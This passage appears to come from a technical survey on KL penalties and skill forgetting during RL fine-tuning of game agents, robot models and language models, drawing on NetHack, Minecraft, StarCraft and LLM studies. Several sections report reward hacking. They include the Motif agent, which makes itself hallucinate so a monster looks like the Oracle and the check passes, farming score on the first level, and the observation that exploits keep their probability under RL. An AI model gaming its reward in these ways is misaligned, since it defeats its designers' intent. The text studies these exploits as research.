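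Forgetting was a smaller concern in this design. Hafner and colleagues froze the main network during reinforcement learning and updated only the small parts that choose actions and estimate future reward. They also began each simulated stretch of play from a moment in the human recordings, so the agent could practice late stages of the game from the start of training, while a VPT agent had to reach them by itself. The penalty applied in those late stages too.

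Dreamer 4 would be a good setting for testing whether the penalty prevents exploits, because the learned reward is an imperfect proxy and success in the real game separately measures what the designers wanted. Reinforcement learning improved real success over the cloned policy, so any errors in the learned reward were not bad enough to spoil the result. But Hafner and colleagues' comparison on the diamond task does not include an agent trained in the world model without the penalty. Such an agent would show whether the penalty was preventing exploits or the learned reward was accurate enough without it.

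## NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a simulated robot arm: direct tests of forgetting

In Minecraft, Baker and colleagues inferred forgetting from an agent that stopped making progress. Wołczyk and colleagues measured forgetting by taking agents at various points in fine-tuning, placing them in later stages of a task that the pretrained network could already handle, and recording how well they did. They ran these tests in two video games, NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge, and on a simulated robot arm. In each, they compared ordinary fine-tuning with several methods of keeping old skills, including two KL penalties.

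### CLOSE and FAR situations

Wołczyk and colleagues call the situations near the start of a task CLOSE and those the agent reaches only after mastering the early ones FAR. While the agent practices in CLOSE situations, its pretrained skills in FAR ones can decay without affecting its reward, so it may have to relearn them when it gets there.

In the paper's toy example, AppleRetrieval, an agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back. It moves right with probability σ(w·o + b), where w and b are its only parameters and σ converts any number into a probability. Pretraining covers only the walk home.

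Suppose c = 0.1 and pretraining starts with both parameters at zero and continues until the agent walks left on the way home 98 percent of the time (w·o + b = −4). Because the observation is small, almost all of this change happens in b, which has the same effect in both directions. The agent therefore also walks left on the way out, away from the apple. To fix this, fine-tuning on the outward walk has to raise w·o + b there from about −3.9 to 4, which also raises the value on the way home from −4 to about 3.8. The agent now reaches the apple and then walks the wrong way 98 percent of the time.

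With c = 2, pretraining changes w more than b, and w pushes the agent in opposite directions on the two walks. The agent already sets off toward the apple 92 percent of the time, and practice on the way out strengthens the walk home. Wołczyk and colleagues trained such agents and found more forgetting when c was smaller or the apple was farther away.

Wołczyk and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a pretrained agent can run into this problem. In a state coverage gap, pretraining covered the FAR situations but not the CLOSE ones. For instance, a robot may know how to pick up an object but not how to open the drawer it must open first. In an imperfect cloning gap, the pretrained agent is a slightly flawed copy of one that can do the whole task. Its small errors accumulate, so it rarely reaches the FAR situations, and its later skills decay while fine-tuning corrects its early mistakes.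 They mention the pretrained Minecraft models as a likely source of the second gap.

### The methods compared

Both KL penalties put the reference policy first in the divergence, but they are computed on different situations. Kickstarting uses situations that the current policy visits, and the other penalty uses situations saved from pretraining. Wołczyk and colleagues call the second penalty behavioral cloning, but "stored-situation penalty" describes the difference better.

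Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the network's parameters instead of changes to its behavior. The penalty is

Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

where θᵢ* is the pretrained value of parameter i and θᵢ is its current value. The weight Fᵢ, taken from the Fisher information matrix, estimates how strongly the policy's action probabilities depend on that parameter. Training can therefore change unimportant parameters cheaply.

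Episodic memory keeps examples from pretraining in the training data. Some reinforcement learning algorithms learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and Wołczyk and colleagues reserved a tenth of it for these examples. They tested this method only on the robot arm, because only the algorithm they used for that task has a replay buffer.

### NetHack

In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon of many levels, fighting monsters, finding food and collecting equipment. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so an agent cannot get through by memorizing the layout. Wołczyk and colleagues rewarded their agents for raising the game's score, which early on depends mostly on killing monsters and reaching new levels.

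The starting network came from earlier work by other researchers. It was trained by behavior cloning on 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a hand-written program that was the best NetHack bot. This reference policy scored about 5,200 points but, unlike AutoAscend, rarely left the first level. This is an imperfect cloning gap, with the first level as CLOSE and the rest of the dungeon as FAR.

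After fine-tuning, the researchers evaluated each final agent on 1,000 games.

| Agent | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuned without a retention method | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuned with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuned with the stored-situation penalty | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuned with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Ordinary fine-tuning cut the starting score by almost nine-tenths and left the agent slightly worse than one with no pretraining. Kickstarting doubled the starting score, setting a record for neural networks with this character class. The penalty raised the reward that the agents were training on, as the skill-retention explanation predicts.

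Like Baker and colleagues, the researchers turned off the entropy bonus whenever they used a retention method. The unprotected agent kept the bonus, so some of its decline may have come from pressure toward random actions. This pressure is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the bonus was small and the tests from later levels show the loss of particular skills.

The ranking of the two penalties is less certain. The kickstarting coefficient began at 0.5 and shrank during training, while the coefficient for the stored-situation penalty stayed at 2.0. A constant penalty keeps pulling the agent toward a policy that scores about 5,200 points, so kickstarting may have scored higher partly because its coefficient shrank.

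### Montezuma's Revenge and the robot arm

Wołczyk and colleagues set up the other two tasks as state coverage gaps. Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 video game in which an explorer crosses rooms full of traps, with very few rewards. The researchers pretrained an agent on the game from the seventh room onward, then fine-tuned it on the whole game. With the stored-situation penalty, the agent learned faster and reached a higher final score than with ordinary fine-tuning. The results diverged after about 20 million steps, when the agents began to reach the seventh room and the pretrained skills became useful. EWC learned faster than ordinary fine-tuning but leveled off at a lower score.

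The robot arm had to complete four stages in order within one episode: hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull out a peg, and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy had mastered the last two stages but had not been trained on the first two. With the stored-situation penalty, the robot learned to complete all four stages 80 percent of the time. Episodic memory came second and EWC third. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. The robot results have the strongest statistical support in the paper because the researchers repeated each experiment at least 20 times.

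Kickstarting failed completely in both tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues give no figures for this, but they explain that the agent at first visits only CLOSE situations, which the pretrained policy has never encountered. The policy's actions there are arbitrary, but kickstarting still penalizes the agent for departing from them, even as the robot learns a new skill such as using a hammer.

Kickstarting left the later skills unprotected, because its penalty does not apply in situations the agent hasn't visited, and it also interfered with learning the earlier skills. The experiments do not separate these two effects. Testing a version that switched the penalty off in unfamiliar situations would have helped to separate them.

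### Starting the agents in later stages

A low final score can have many causes, so experiments that skip the early stages are more telling. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues let AutoAscend play until it first reached the fourth level, then saved the game, and repeated this to make 200 saves. Throughout fine-tuning, they loaded each save with the agent in control and counted the points it added. Both penalties consistently improved play on the fourth level compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while EWC helped only for a time.

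They ran the same test at the entrance to Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon where the player solves puzzles by pushing boulders into pits. Solving the puzzles brings no immediate reward but gives access to valuable equipment. The unprotected agent forgot how to solve them. The agent trained with kickstarting also had trouble keeping the skill, because its own games contained no Sokoban levels early in training. The stored-situation penalty preserved the skill, since AutoAscend's saved games kept providing examples of Sokoban.

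This is the clearest evidence that a penalty on visited situations does not directly protect a skill the agent has stopped using. However, the skill made little difference to the final ranking. In full games, the agent with the stored-situation penalty reached an average depth of less than two levels and solved essentially no Sokoban puzzles, because it almost never got to them. The kickstarted agent, which had retained less of this skill, scored much higher. The penalty that best preserves a skill is therefore not always the one that earns the most reward.

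In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers placed agents in the seventh room and recorded how often they collected something or left by a new exit. The unprotected agent's success rate fell while it practiced in earlier rooms. The rate began to recover once the agent reached the seventh room in normal play, but never returned to the pretrained level. With EWC or the stored-situation penalty, it stayed close to that level throughout. The stored-situation penalty also reduced the early loss in similar experiments with other starting rooms, except the fourteenth.

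For the robot, Wołczyk and colleagues also tracked how much probability the network gave to the pretrained policy's actions as it changed. After 100,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the network still gave high probability to some of the correct actions for pushing an object around the wall, but its success rate on this stage of the task had already fallen to zero. After 500,000 steps, the probabilities had collapsed everywhere. The robot eventually relearned the stage with a noticeably different policy, which suggests that it found a new solution instead of recovering the old one.

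### Changing the order of the stages

If the CLOSE and FAR explanation is right, forgetting should depend on when the agent needs its old skills. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this by keeping the same network and pretraining but putting the two familiar robot stages first and the two unfamiliar ones last. The agent could then practice its old skills from the beginning. It no longer forgot them, and ordinary fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods or sometimes slightly better.

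They also varied the number of unfamiliar stages before the familiar ones. The table gives their measure of how much pretraining helped the robot learn to push the object around the wall. A value of 1 would mean perfect success throughout training, and 0 means no benefit over training from scratch.

| Unfamiliar stages first | No retention method | EWC | Stored-situation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
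| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Without a retention method, the benefit was small even after a single unfamiliar stage, and the margin of error includes zero in every row. The stored-situation penalty kept nearly all of the benefit however long the agent had to wait. The main robot experiments used 10,000 stored examples, but 100 were enough for good final performance, though performance dropped more at the start.

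Another experiment suggests that even a small difference between the early and late situations can cause forgetting. The researchers gave the robot four stages, made up of the two familiar tasks repeated in order, and added a constant to every number it observed in the first two. Adding 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused a total loss. Among the fairly small networks they tried, larger ones did not reliably forget less.

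### When a penalty on visited situations is enough

Kickstarting produced the best overall score in NetHack and improved play on the fourth level, even though the pretrained agent rarely left the first level and so the penalty almost never applied on later ones. This seems odd at first, given the preceding results.

The likely explanation is that the pretrained NetHack policy was already competent on the first level. Staying close to it there kept the agent alive and advancing, so the agent still reached deeper levels, where the penalty also applied. A penalty on visited situations can indirectly preserve later skills if the reference policy can reach the situations where they are needed. In the other two tasks it could not, so copying it in the early stages did not get the agent to the later ones.

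The Minecraft case is closer to NetHack than to the other two because its reference policy had also learned from whole games. This makes it more plausible that the penalty in Minecraft preserved unused skills, but the Sokoban result is a reason not to assume that it preserved all of them.

Wołczyk and colleagues add that any retention method can do harm when the pretrained policy is poor, because it preserves bad behavior. A designer using stored situations also has to know which ones are worth storing.

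### Later work without stored data

Storing pretraining data can be expensive, and privacy or licensing can make it impossible. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to fine-tune without it. They studied agents pretrained on recorded experience both to choose actions and to estimate the future reward of each action. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of two standard methods fell to nearly zero when fine-tuning began without the old data, and never recovered.

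Zhou and colleagues traced the collapse to the estimates of future reward. The pretrained network gave unrealistically low values to unfamiliar actions, and early updates spread those low values to the actions the agent was taking. By the time the estimates recovered, the policy had lost its skill. To prevent this, they let the frozen pretrained policy act for the first 5,000 steps and trained on that experience before continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning. This outperformed earlier methods, including ones that kept the old data, because keeping it slowed later learning.

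This changes the proposed remedy more than the diagnosis. Wołczyk and colleagues protected only the part of the network that chooses actions, so they would not have found a fault in the reward estimates. But a warmup with the frozen policy collects examples only of situations that the policy can reach, so in the four-stage robot task it would have produced many failed attempts at hammering and no experience of the last two stages.

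*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) reports a second cause of failure in the same setting. Many methods train a model of the recorded behavior and keep updating it during fine-tuning. Without the original recordings, the model learns to imitate the agent's own recent actions, and the pretrained behavior disappears. Varying the weight on this imitation from a tenth to ten times its usual value did not prevent the collapse. Freezing the model prevented it across 35 simulated robot and locomotion tasks, while other parts of the agent kept learning which of the model's suggestions to follow.

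In one of the three methods Islam and colleagues tested, a separate network chooses the actions, and training penalizes it for differing from the frozen model in situations from the agent's own experience. This is close to kickstarting, but the penalty compares the actions themselves instead of using a KL divergence. Without the penalty, success fell to zero. So a penalty on visited situations can be essential when the reference policy stays fixed and is competent in those situations.

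Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found a related problem in language models, which lose solutions even while training on a fixed set of problems. Rehearsing past successes generally works better than a KL penalty toward the starting model. One reason they give is that the penalty preserves only what the model could do at the start, not what it has learned since.

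### The exploits these experiments left out

NetHack would be a natural place to test exploit suppression, because its score is easy to exploit. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can raise the score indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on early levels in this way. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that expert players can win the game while keeping their score low.

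Wołczyk and colleagues' unpenalized agent also stayed on the first level, but it scored only 647 points, so it was hardly exploiting anything. The penalized agents scored higher, went deeper, collected more gold and explored more of the map. If the penalty had worked by suppressing exploits, the unpenalized agent would have earned the higher training reward. Wołczyk and colleagues treated the score as a reasonable measure of progress and did not look for exploits. In the robot task, success was itself the goal.

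The researchers did anticipate one exploit in the robot task. The arm earned reward at every step until it completed a stage, so an agent could have collected more by staying close to success without finishing. They prevented this by changing the reward rather than relying on the penalty. With the change, finishing early gave the robot 1.5 times the reward it would have earned in the remaining time at its current rate.

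Another NetHack project produced a much stranger exploit. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to choose between messages from the game, then trained a reward function on those choices. It added a bonus for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agent succeeded about 30 percent of the time (40 percent according to Dharna and colleagues) on a task where earlier methods had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

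The researchers watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees monsters in randomly changing forms. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking and waited for it to look like the Oracle. The software checked only what appeared on the screen, so it counted the task as complete.

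Agents trained only on the bonus for finding the Oracle did not discover this trick. An agent whose reward came from a reworded version of the language model's instructions did not discover it either, and went down the dungeon as intended. Klissarov and colleagues also tested a corrected task in which success while hallucinating did not count, and their method still worked, though less often.

None of these agents had a pretrained policy to stay close to, so the case does not show whether a KL penalty would have prevented the exploit. Testing this may be difficult, because the agent needed considerable skill to reach the exploit, and the less capable agents avoided it only because they never got that far. A penalty that preserves skill could therefore make some exploits more likely, and an unpenalized agent that has forgotten how to play may look safe only because it plays too badly to reach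 them.

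## Large language and robot models: does retention need a penalty?

In the game experiments, agents trained without a retention method often lost most of their pretrained skill. By contrast, several groups trained large language models by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty and found that the models lost little of their earlier ability. There is fairly good evidence that a model forgets less if it stays close to its starting policy. But much of that evidence comes from experiments that used no penalty, so it does not show that a penalty is needed to keep a model close.

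### Forgetting at equal performance

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from another source, and is the language-model version of behavior cloning. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve math problems, answer chemistry questions or call software tools. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there was no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming.

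A model that has learned little of a new task has usually forgotten little too, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning eroded them. The difference was largest in math. In chemistry, supervised fine-tuning showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

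The supervised answers in math and chemistry came from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, while GRPO used the model's own answers. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, and supervised fine-tuning does not. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry task. A method that reinforced only the model's own correct answers forgot as little as GRPO. Another method, which learned from both right and wrong answers written by other models, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. GRPO's advantage therefore came from using on-policy data, which the current policy generates.

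### Divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor they found was the reference-first KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. Computing it requires no data from the old tasks.

"RL's Razor" studied the relationship between divergence and forgetting most closely in a toy problem. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, with any digit of the right parity counted as a correct label. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still classified clothing. A curve based on the reference-first divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93 percent for the policy-first divergence and at most 58 percent for measures of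 how far the network's parameters had moved. In the language experiments, the reference-first divergence explained 71 percent.

These are correlations, but Shenfeld and colleagues deliberately changed the divergence in one experiment on the toy problem. For each digit, they calculated the correct labeling closest to the pretrained network's predictions, then used these labelings for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training can preserve old abilities if its target is close enough to the pretrained network's predictions. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why a large shift on the new task damages performance on old ones.

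### The nearest of many solutions

They argue that reinforcement learning shifts the policy only slightly because most tasks have many good solutions and on-policy training tends toward the nearest one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly by method A 30 percent of the time, correctly by method B 10 percent of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers leaves A with 75 percent and B with 25 percent. Of all the policies that always answer correctly, this one has the smallest policy-first divergence from the original, ln(1/0.40), or about 0.92. Supervised training on examples that all use method B would end at a divergence of ln(1/0.10), or about 2.30.

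Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training with a success-or-failure reward converges to the nearest perfect policy. The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies, which neural networks generally do not form. It also uses the policy-first divergence, but the reference-first divergence predicted forgetting better.

As the penalty coefficient β shrinks toward zero, the penalized optimum approaches the nearest perfect policy, since correct answers keep their original relative odds. This helps to answer a worry in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, which warns that with β at zero the objective no longer refers to the base model. That is true, but training still starts from the base model and learns from what it writes.

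This bias does not protect against exploits. A model can retain all its old abilities and still learn to cheat on the new task. If an exploit earns the reward, it counts as a correct answer and keeps its share of the probability. On a question that the model cannot solve honestly, the exploit may be the only answer that earns a reward, and the nearest policy that earns full reward then uses it every time.

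### Data from the model itself

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested it on the other two tasks, on competition math and on two safety datasets. The table gives their results for the larger models in percentage points. A negative loss means the other abilities improved.

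| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
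| Qwen, 7 billion | Arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, which could have caused the results in the table. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with the coefficient at zero. The balance of gain and loss stayed about the same in every case except Llama models learning to follow instructions. With the penalty in place, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had also lost the most on that task, so the penalty may matter more when learning a task does more damage to old abilities.

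They also varied how fresh the data was. A model trained on correct answers it had written before training began still forgot a great deal. It forgot little or nothing when it wrote a new set at the start of each pass through the data. Approximately on-policy data was enough to limit forgetting without reinforcement learning or a penalty.

To explain the pattern, Chen and colleagues simulated a policy as a probability curve with one or two humps. Supervised training toward a new target stretched the curve to cover it, which drew probability away from old behavior. With two humps, on-policy training could move the second toward the target and leave the first in place, though it began to cause forgetting when the target was far away. With only one hump, on-policy training caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training.

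### Where the two explanations differ

Both papers attribute retention to on-policy data and find that an explicit penalty is usually unnecessary. They disagree about how well divergence explains forgetting. Across their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. Pooling different tasks may partly explain the weak correlation, because divergences were many times larger on the arithmetic puzzle than on the other tasks. But even within a single task, greater divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points after learning general knowledge from its own earlier answers, with a divergence of 39, and 28.9 points after learning it from another model's answers, with a divergence of 48.

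The result for training on the model's own earlier answers also fits poorly with the nearest-solution theory. Shenfeld and colleagues construct the nearest perfect policy by keeping only the starting model's correct answers, so training on those answers should aim at a close target. Yet the small Llama model ended with a divergence of 797 on the arithmetic puzzle, compared with 71 under GRPO. Repeated training on a few fixed answers per question probably pushed the model well past that target, toward those particular texts.

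Adding a penalty to supervised training does not reliably prevent forgetting either. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) tested three penalty coefficients on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, while stronger ones could reduce learning of the new task without restoring old abilities. The penalty applied only to answers from the new task, so it did not directly constrain behavior on other tasks.

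### Several tasks in a row

Training on one task after another is a harder test. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a model that reads both text and images on seven tasks in sequence. On average, accuracy ended 10.4 points below its peak with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points below with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty lowered final average accuracy only slightly, from 60.0 to 59.5 percent.

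That small difference understates the penalty's value. Without the penalty, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and the researchers had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times to get a usable result. Results were mixed on a test of whether the model reports objects that are absent from a picture. When the model reasoned step by step, it scored 88.5 with the penalty and 74.2 without it, compared with 86.6 before training. When it answered directly, the unpenalized model did better, scoring 87.6 against 84.0.

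Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that such studies understated forgetting by using old datasets that the models might have seen in pretraining. They chose five recent tasks less familiar to the models, including navigation and reading financial charts. With a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO without a penalty averaged 59.3 percent on each task just after learning it, but 48.5 percent after training on all five. With a penalty, the figures were 58.7 and 52.2 percent. The penalty helped retention in this model, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across three model sizes, and it consistently reduced learning of new tasks.

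Their diagnosis resembles the one from NetHack: the usual penalty covers only the current task. They prove that a reference-first divergence, measured on the old task and on texts that the old policy would write, limits how far performance on that task can fall. A trainer who stored old data could penalize this divergence directly. Their method avoids the storage by penalizing changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, much as elastic weight consolidation protects important parameters. It averaged 69.7 percent just after learning and 67.3 percent at the end. A penalty can therefore help a great deal with retention, but only if it protects behavior on the earlier tasks.

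### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Developers of reasoning models have mostly debated the penalty in terms of learning speed and stability, not forgetting. Luo and colleagues note that DAPO and GSPO, two training methods related to GRPO, omit the penalty to give the model more capacity to learn. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without it, and explains that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. In the paper's tests on automatically checked grade-school math, a model with half a billion parameters reached 52.1 percent accuracy without a penalty and 44.2 percent with one. At 1.5 billion parameters, the difference was only half a percentage point.

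Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, also found that smaller penalty coefficients improved scores on math and on college science questions outside the training task. But they also tried asynchronous training, a faster arrangement in which the model learns from answers written by an older version of itself. This training was unstable without a penalty, and a coefficient of 0.005 stabilized it, provided the software computed the penalty suitably.

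Others kept the penalty after training collapsed without it. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented the collapse. A coefficient this small can hardly keep the final policy near its starting point, since under the formula for the penalized optimum, a reward difference of 1 could still multiply an answer's relative odds by exp(10,000). The penalty more likely helped by steadying the updates.

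*Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives the fullest defense of the penalty, which it keeps to maintain variety in the model's answers, stabilize training and reduce overfitting to spurious rewards. Other developers had argued that a model must move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. The paper replies that this often applies to base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning, and that a model that already reasons coherently still benefits from the penalty.

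Most of these decisions are weak evidence about retention, because the developers judged the penalty mainly by scores on the tasks they were training the models on. Shen and colleagues did measure lost solutions. In programming, where the starting model could already solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts, a stronger penalty preserved most of that ability but sharply limited improvement.

### Resetting the reference policy

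*Scaling Up RL* combines the penalty with reference resets. As training moves the policy away from its reference, the penalty grows and can dominate the objective, shrinking updates and stalling progress. The developers therefore periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the trained policy and restart the optimizer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a moving reference, but to keep the model from changing too quickly. Its reward favors short answers, so a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

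A reset gives up some of the connection to the original model. If training reaches the penalized optimum before each reset, every round multiplies an answer's probability by another factor of exp(r/β). Ackermann and colleagues show that i rounds are then equivalent to a single round with a coefficient of β/i. In the earlier example with β = 1, the exploit's probability would be 0.0027 after one round and 0.96 after ten. (Ackermann and colleagues also found that resets can make learned rewards more accurate, which the formula does not capture.)

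Resetting the reference policy lets the penalty protect skills learned since the start of training, which a fixed reference would not protect. But the new reference also lacks any skills the policy has already forgotten, so the penalty no longer pushes the policy to recover them.

### Robot models

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. Developers usually build them from models pretrained on web images and text, then train them to imitate robot demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one such model, the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA, to pick up a can in a simulator. They compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty against supervised training on successful attempts by another robot model, and tested for forgetting by having the robot open and close drawers. As with the language models, both methods improved the new skill, but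 only reinforcement learning largely preserved the old one.

The experiment covers only one new task and one family of old ones, and has no penalized run for comparison. *CRL-VLA* (2026) comes closer to isolating the penalty's effect. It varies the penalty coefficient while a robot model learns a series of tasks, and a value of about 0.01 worked best. Stronger penalties restricted learning too much, and weaker ones let the policy drift in ways that could harm old tasks. This suggests that a penalty can still help in longer task sequences, as it did for the Minecraft agent ROCKET-3, whose training collapsed without one.

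Broad pretraining may itself protect robot models from forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that these models resist forgetting when they learn new tasks in succession. If pretraining does protect them, the penalty will tend to show a smaller benefit in tests on a large pretrained model than in tests on a small network trained for a single game.

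### Why the game agents forgot more

On-policy data cannot fully prevent forgetting, because the Minecraft and NetHack agents also learned from their own play and still fell far behind without a penalty. Language models can reach every part of the task they train on from the start, but that is not enough to explain why they would keep the abilities that unrelated benchmarks test. Training never exercises those abilities, just as early play in a game never exercises later skills.

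The difference more likely depends on how far the policy has to move. The language models could usually answer some of the new questions already, so a modest change in their output probabilities was enough. The simulated robot arm had to learn two new stages. Luo and colleagues' unfamiliar tasks and Chen and colleagues' simulation with a distant target both fit this explanation. NetHack fits less well, because its pretrained agent was already competent on the first level and still lost most of its score.

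Narrow pretraining may account for some of the remaining difference. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes models trained to find paths through a network of points. These models had learned little besides that task, much like a neural network that has played only one game. Without a penalty, they kept forgetting routes from their earlier training, while a strong penalty made it harder for them to learn new ones.

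The amount of training also differs. Chen and colleagues' models made two passes through 10,000 to 13,000 examples, or roughly 200 to 300 updates, while Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agents trained for 4,000 iterations. In a long game, losing a skill also lowers the agent's later reward, whereas a language model can keep improving at its new task after losing an unrelated ability.

Language models that act as agents over many steps may come to resemble the game agents more closely. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a system in which one language model chooses actions, predicts their consequences and suggests improvements. Training did not directly reinforce some of these roles, and the model became steadily worse at following the instructions for them. In every run, the score eventually collapsed to zero. The system learned partly from older data, so this result does not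 contradict the findings about on-policy training. The developers stopped training before the collapse and also considered applying a KL penalty to the roles that training did not directly reinforce.

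## StarCraft, Diplomacy and driving: staying close to human play

Some developers penalize an agent for departing from human behavior because it will play or drive among people. An agent that practices only with copies of itself can learn to do well with them and still fail with a human partner, even if it has forgotten nothing and its reward is accurate. Human compatibility is therefore a separate reason for the penalty. The best evidence for it comes from the board game Diplomacy and driving simulators. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent from which Baker and colleagues borrowed their Minecraft penalty, used human play mainly for other purposes.

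### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play better than 99.8 percent of ranked human players.

The researchers first trained a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. This policy alone ranked above 84 percent of human players. AlphaStar then started reinforcement learning from the policy's parameters, with a KL penalty throughout for departing from it. The researchers also occasionally reset some of AlphaStar's training opponents to the same policy. In some games, AlphaStar received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player built the first 20 buildings and units.

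Vinyals and colleagues say they used human data to help the agent explore and to preserve a variety of strategies. Suppose an agent fights well with ground units but has never used aircraft well. Its first clumsy attempts with aircraft lose games, so training teaches it to stop building them before it can learn how to use them. The penalty keeps the agent trying such strategies until it has had time to improve them. This is close to skill retention, except that the agent may not yet be good at the strategy the penalty preserves.

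To measure the value of human data, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with one map, one playable faction and shorter training. They rated the agents on an Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
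| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning improved on imitation by 464 points with the penalty, but by only 84 without it. The penalty is unlikely to have helped by suppressing exploits, because the main reward was for winning, which was what the designers wanted. But the experiment measured only playing strength, so it does not show whether the penalty improved exploration or preserved existing skills.

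Vinyals and colleagues credit human data with preventing something like an exploit. AlphaStar could select groups of units anywhere on the map and aim at places outside its camera view more accurately than people can. They write that it did not seem to take advantage of these abilities "because of the human prior". They support this with a professional player's assessment that the agent played fairly, but they report no comparison with an agent trained without the penalty.

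### Why practice with copies is not enough

StarCraft is a two-player zero-sum game, so an agent doesn't need to be understood by its opponent. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that sound self-play methods for such games lead to a strategy that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee doesn't hold when a game involves cooperation, because there may be many equally good conventions and people may use only a few. For example, two agents that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

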